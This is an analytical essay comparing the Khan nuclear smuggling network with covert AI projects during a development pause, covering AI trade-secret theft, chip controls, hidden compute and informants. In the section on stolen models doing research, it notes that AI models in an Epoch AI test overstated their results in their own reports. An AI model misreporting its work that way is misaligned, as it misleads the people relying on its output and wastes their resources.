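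The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how far good algorithms can make up for fewer chips. Its V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American ones on several tests, although DeepSeek reportedly used about a tenth of the compute. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but this left out earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware, so this was a large project that relied on more than good algorithms.

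### The Google engineer

In the best-known criminal case about AI secrets, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, stole plans for the hardware and software used to train models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents were closer to the layout of an enrichment plant than to the drawing of a centrifuge, because they described Google's own AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

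While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own company in China, which Business Today (2026) names as Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He resigned in December 2023, eight months after he finished copying the documents.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

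Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge overturned the espionage convictions after finding too little evidence that Ding had meant to help China's government or knew that he would. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

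In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500 and the restitution as nearly $190,000, while Business Today puts the fine at $25,000. The United States then sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

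Like Khan, Ding used legitimate access to collect material while planning work in another country. But Khan went home to a government that had decided to build a bomb and had money and a nuclear organization, and the court found no proof that Ding had such a sponsor in mind. If his lawyer was right that he never used the documents, the theft helped nobody. Even with a sponsor, he would have needed a factory able to make Google's chips or a large supply of another company's chips.

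### Hands-on skill and the supply of chips

A secret Chinese project to build chipmaking machines is a closer parallel to Khan's work in Pakistan. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has blocked their sale to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there.

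Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Recruits worked under false names, even among former colleagues. The project took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer.

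The project also tries to spread the veterans' skill. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while a camera over each desk records their work, and those who succeed get a bonus. Khan similarly needed young engineers at Kahuta to learn by practice what the Dutch drawings left out.

The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not made a working chip by December 2025, and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that it still had not by August 2026. One obstacle is the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The former ASML engineers knew how to use these parts, but that did not give China a company able to make them, and Khan's network had the same problem with Libya's rotors.

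Forecasts of when China will succeed differ mainly because they use different measures of success. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) considers machines in large-scale commercial use and takes the late 2030s as its starting point. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. China can learn from ASML's example, but each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. The gap with ASML was still wide in October 2026, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

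Because this case is about making chips, it may overstate how much hands-on skill matters in AI research. AI researchers also learn some things by practice, such as how to tell why a training run is going wrong. But they can test an idea on a computer in hours or days, while the mirrors in an EUV machine take months to make. A team with enough compute could therefore make up for missing experience faster than KRL or the Shenzhen laboratory could.

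Supplier contacts probably matter less in AI than they did for Khan. Pakistan learned from his list which little-known companies could make parts good enough for a centrifuge. The companies that design and make the leading AI chips are well known, and the obstacle for some buyers is export controls. A useful contact would be a trader willing to ignore the controls, and a middleman such as Tahir is more likely to know one than an AI researcher is. A state that already has large data centers would not need such contacts.

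### What a project can get without stealing

Much of what an insider could steal soon becomes available legally, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general lag at about four months in September. The gap is larger for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind.

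On these figures, someone who stole the weights of the best released model would be three to seven months ahead of someone who waited for a comparable free model. Khan's customers had no free centrifuges to wait for.

The gap understates how much some thefts would help a thief. It is measured between released models, so the weights of a stronger model that a company had kept to itself could put a thief further ahead. A lead of a few months could also be decisive if the newest model was the first with some dangerous ability. And the gap stays small only while developers keep publishing good models, which they might stop doing during a pause.

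Rapid progress in AI also shortens the time that what is stolen stays useful. URENCO's designs from the early 1970s were still useful to Iran 30 years later, because the amount of separative work needed for a bomb does not change. A project that wants to match the leading AI companies has to keep up as they improve. But if a project needs only a particular ability, stolen weights would stay as useful as they were when stolen.

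Insights also spread legally when researchers publish them or outsiders infer them from how a product behaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an example of an idea that competitors could easily notice and reproduce.

Employees can also change jobs. ASML told Reuters that it "cannot control or restrict where former employees work", though confidentiality clauses still bind them. European privacy law limits how closely the company can track them, and the clauses are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing.

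For a state with money, hiring is often safer than theft, because a court may find it hard to separate a recruit's general skill from their old employer's secrets. Recruits can also solve new problems. Theft adds what nobody can memorize, such as a large codebase or the model weights. The most useful recruit would bring both skill and stolen material, as Khan did when he brought drawings he knew how to read.

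### When the stolen goods can do research

Model weights differ from centrifuges most in that a model can help build its successor. Iran's engineers had to meet Khan's middlemen up to ten times to ask why their centrifuges kept breaking. Someone with stolen weights could ask the model such questions, and have it write code and run experiments. The weights would then supply some of the expertise of the people who had stayed behind.

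How much expertise public AI models could supply is changing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, found that public models can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months.

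Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to match a training method that human researchers had recently invented and the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2 percent.

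Two newer models had already learned about the method in training, and they did better but still did not fully solve the task. Knowing about the method was not enough to make it work, which looks like the old gap between explicit and tacit knowledge, though a larger budget for experiments might have helped. Because models can learn recent research findings in training, anyone who obtains a model's weights can also obtain those findings without any documents.

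The models' reports also overstated their results. Google or OpenAI has experienced researchers who can catch such errors. A covert project that stole weights because it lacked good researchers might believe the reports and waste its chips on methods that do not work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar weakness in ordinary tasks. Epoch AI tried six models on work its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

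For now, stolen weights would be most useful to a project that already has capable researchers, who could give the model much of their routine work and check its output. But the Epoch test covered only one invention, and its results may soon be out of date. At the rate of doubling METR reports, models would handle tasks about ten times as long after one year.

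## What the case suggests about secret AI projects during a pause

A pause would stop only the developers who obeyed it, so a covert project could catch up with the leading companies and then overtake them. Insiders could help it catch up by sharing what those companies already know. Stolen weights and methods might bring the project level with the best existing models, but the paused companies would have no better models to steal. To get ahead, the project would need its own chips and research, and it would have to stay hidden while it used them.

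Some advocates of a pause have tried to answer this worry. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and restrict research on better methods. It would also require owners to use monitored facilities for any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

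*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends slowing AI down rather than stopping it. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China inspect each other's data centers and together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. *AI 2040* gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing the United States "could be a goal in itself", so China might gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed. The reader is right that a small chance of winning outright doesn't by itself make cheating unattractive, although the deal would also slow China's open projects, and China would risk punishment if caught.

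### How a pause changes the value of secrets

Khan took the centrifuge designs in 1975, and the network first sold them to Iran in 1987. By then, better security in the Netherlands could not have helped. A pause likewise could not recall anything that had leaked before it began. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists securing AI companies' existing algorithms and data among 28 possible ways to enforce limits on research. Scher expects this to delay covert projects at first, but not to give lasting assurance that they have made no progress.

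However, AI secrets go out of date much faster than centrifuge designs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that each year, better methods roughly triple what developers get from the same compute. At that rate, a project using methods that were two years old when the pause began would need about nine times as much compute as one using the latest methods. Leaks from the last year or so before a pause would therefore matter most, and a theft as early as Khan's would matter little.

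Once a pause began, the secrets would age more slowly. Scher's informal guess is that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, if people believed that governments would enforce the ban. Suppose it fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion. Methods stolen on the first day would then fall behind over two years by a factor of only:

3^(0.1 × 2) ≈ 1.25

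Without a pause, the factor would be nine. Progress might not slow in proportion to effort, but the stolen methods would keep most of their value. Companies would have to guard their secrets for as long as the pause lasted, even though they would have less commercial reason to pay for security. But they would also produce few new secrets, so a spy who stayed at a paused company would have little to add after the first theft.

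The companies' researchers could become a bigger problem than their files. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research. During a pause, companies could still sell access to existing models, but many of these people would lose the work they were best at, and a covert project could offer it to them. Prison sentences and social stigma would deter most, but a covert project would need only a small fraction, much as Pakistan needed only one Khan. Governments could reduce the temptation by paying them to do other research, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

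People who want to slow AI disagree about whether secrecy would help. One critic of *AI 2040* wants governments to let only researchers with security clearances see advanced methods. Plan A does nearly the opposite and makes research ideas public. Insiders couldn't sell ideas that were already public, but a covert project would get them without needing an insider. Plan A therefore slows the discovery of new methods and lets the legal projects improve mainly by adding chips. A defender of the plan explained why in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the extra chips would be "dry tinder", because if the deal collapsed, companies could quickly use them for the research the deal had held back.

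### Are chips easier to control than centrifuges?

Governments never got Khan's drawings back, but they could seize hardware, and Libya never received the rotors it needed. This suggests that governments should control equipment rather than knowledge. Kemp objected that centrifuge controls became less effective as ordinary industry became able to make a simple centrifuge.

AI chips have not reached that point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the EUV machines used to print the processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory capable of producing leading AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. Inspectors at a handful of known sites could therefore count nearly every new chip. China's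 attempt to build its own EUV machines could eventually weaken this control.

In another respect, chips are harder to control than centrifuge parts. Emerson's staff became suspicious of Pakistan's interest in inverters because hardly anyone needed that type. Thousands of ordinary businesses buy AI chips, so an order for them looks normal. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China. At the price in MIRI's draft treaty, that would buy about 5,000 H100s. This case shows that smugglers can attempt shipments of this size and that investigators can catch them, but not how many other shipments got through.

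NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, a study of illicit nuclear trade, found that buyers who use front companies and forged documents too often escape detection, but leave traces in public data. Investigators could search for similar traces in the chip trade, and a register of every chip would make a missing one easier to notice.

The chips already sold are a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

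The best argument against relying on chip controls is that some research needs very few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to surpass the best existing models would need more chips to test its ideas and then train a model with them. It might try to spread this work over many small sites, which is a concern because the draft treaty doesn't require clusters below 16 H100s to be registered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses this problem.

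### How large a project could stay hidden

A covert data center is hard to find if it is small, but a small one also takes longer to train a model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a project uses half of that capacity, the training time in seconds is:

operations needed ÷ (number of chips × 5 × 10^14)

The table applies this to the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft and to the 10^27 limit in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The descriptions of what an outsider would see also come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

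| Size in H100s | What an outsider would see | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant for the building's size | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |

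If dangerous models need only 10^24 operations to train, a project could train one in a container that satellites would never detect. If they need 10^27, training one within a year or two would take a site with at least tens of thousands of chips. MIRI chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Companies have already released some models that took four or five times as many operations as that limit, so a model just over it would not necessarily be dangerous. But better methods reduce the number of operations needed, so small sites become more worrying over time.

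Published estimates of what a state could hide depend heavily on their assumptions:

- Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find most sites above 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure rests on one public study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.
- The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. This is an 80 percent interval. It assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both countries act competently.
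- Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan's authors expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the case for the plan, write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that owners could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

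The last three come from the same plan, so they don't confirm one another. But the plan's interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, which overlaps with Koopmanschap and Barten's range for a concealed site. Both groups want international limits on AI and so have some reason to be optimistic about enforcing them, yet both accept that a determined state could probably hide tens of thousands of chips.

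Most of these figures describe how many chips a state could hide, but not for how long. The "more than a decade" is the time the project would need, and it is the most fragile estimate because it depends on how good AI already is when the deal begins. In the same discussion, a defender of Plan A called covert projects "much more worrying" if the deal started only after AI had begun to speed up research dramatically.

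### Could a stolen model replace a skilled team?

Libya had money, drawings and crates of parts but never completed a cascade, while Pakistan, which had engineers and an organization, built a plant. If AI works the same way, governments should worry more about stolen weights reaching a state that already has good AI companies and large data centers than one with no AI researchers.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, study how AI might help states build nuclear weapons, and they doubt that a lack of skill will hold states back for long. They expect AI to make up for some of the tacit knowledge that past programs lacked. Montgomery argues that states struggle to absorb new technology, but Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states already have people who know how to use it. As a comparison, they note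 that Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations.

Using AI is easier than improving it, though. In Epoch AI's test, even the best model fell far short of a recent human invention in AI training. A state without researchers could run a stolen model, but if the model had these limits, the state would have trouble building a better one.

This protection could disappear suddenly. Scher points out that most AI research now requires both human experts and compute, but once models can do the research, it will require only compute. A project could then run thousands of copies of a stolen model, whereas no centrifuge buyer could copy a human expert. Governments would also lose one of their best ways to find a covert project, tracking the people able to work on it. Scher suggests stopping companies from developing models that can do research on their own or, failing that,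 keeping such models from spreading. The second option is weak against the buyers who matter most, because Scher doubts that company security would hold against a well-resourced state.

### Would somebody talk?

Khan's order from Libya involved so many people that some were almost bound to inform on him. If *n* people work on a project and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

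1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person in a secret project had a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 18 percent with ten people and 87 percent with a hundred. The 2 percent is only an illustration. The calculation also treats the chances as independent, which they would not be, because a state can choose loyal people, isolate them and threaten all of them at once.

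Khan's network still sold centrifuge technology for about 13 years before Western governments understood what it was doing. One reason is that a report helps only if someone acts on it. For example, nobody properly investigated Frits Veerman's detailed 1976 warning for almost three years.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which some AI company employees are in much the same position. They fear that a new system threatens national security, but they don't know whom to contact or at what point anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends that the US government regularly interview employees, run a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and place inspectors inside the companies. These measures would help catch an insider who was passing secrets out of a known company. They would do less to expose a state's own secret laboratory,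 because its staff could hardly call a foreign hotline safely.

For that case, Scher proposes anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. The rewards are modeled on an American program for financial crimes that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The Tinner brothers spent years in custody after helping the CIA, which shows why an informant would want legal protection as well as money.

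A covert AI project might also need fewer people than Khan did. A state that already owned enough chips would not need workshops in Malaysia or middlemen in Dubai, and the most useful informants on Khan's network came from that commercial side. AI could also do some of the staff's work. But a state's secrets can still leak. People who knew about China's secret chip laboratory in Shenzhen described it to Reuters within a year of its completing a prototype.

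### How long governments could watch

British and American intelligence services watched Khan's network for 42 months, from April 2000 to October 2003, while they identified its members and gathered evidence. Governments that discovered a covert AI project would have similar reasons to wait, since they would want to find all its sites and protect their informants.

If the length of software task AI can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, 42 months would bring nearly 12 doublings:

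2^(42/3.6) ≈ 3,200

A model that could complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours would by then complete tasks that take more than 40 working years. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, but even one year of it would make the tasks ten times longer. By this measure, it would be reckless to watch a secret AI project for as long as the intelligence services watched Khan.

But a covert project is unlikely to move that fast during a pause. METR's rate comes from companies with huge numbers of researchers and rapidly growing compute, while a hidden project would have a small staff and could add few chips without risking discovery. If each doubling took it ten times as long, its models would improve only a little more than twofold in 42 months. There could therefore be a few months or several years to watch the project, depending on how fast it moved.

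Outsiders would find that speed hard to judge. American analysts had followed Libya's purchases without knowing whether its engineers could use what they bought. Analysts watching an AI project might be able to count its chips without knowing how good its models were. They would misjudge its speed most if AI had started doing the project's research, because progress could then speed up without any new purchases or recruits for them to notice.

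Early action would also achieve more against a covert AI project than it would have against Khan. Seizing centrifuges in 2000 would have left his suppliers free to make more. An AI project that lost its chips during a pause would have trouble replacing them, as long as inspectors controlled new production. Without chips it could not train, even if it kept copies of its weights. But governments would have to find most of the chips, because a partial raid would warn the project to move the rest.

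Both considerations favor acting sooner than the British and American services did, and deciding beforehand what evidence would be enough to stop watching and act. Evidence that a project was about to train a model more capable than the best existing ones would be a reasonable threshold. Governments would still have to agree to act. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. MIRI's draft allows responses that escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a dangerous project. A government would probably have to show other members its evidence before they supported the harsher steps, which might expose the informant who supplied it.

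### The networks nobody found

Historians can study Khan's network because governments eventually exposed it. If governments expose half of all such networks, there is on average one unknown network for each known one. If they expose a tenth, there are nine. Finding one large network is compatible with either rate, so it can't show how likely a covert project is to be caught.

The same problem affects studies of official inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties have had no known major failures and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Weaker earlier systems did miss some. Allison and Herzog give the example of Iraq, where inspectors mostly missed a large secret program until 1991, and observe that monitoring has tended to improve only after such a crisis. Before 1991, the older system's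 record would have looked better than it was.

The Khan case probably makes informants look more reliable than they are. Informants helped to expose Khan's network, but a network whose members all kept quiet would not be in the historical record. Such missing cases matter less for the comparison with AI chipmaking, because its concentration in a few companies can be checked today.

There is a limit to what a secret nuclear weapons program can achieve unnoticed. A state that wants to be sure a new design works usually tests it, and about 300 sensor stations around the world monitor for explosions. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. A government that secretly built the most capable model could use it for research or intelligence work for years without revealing that it existed.
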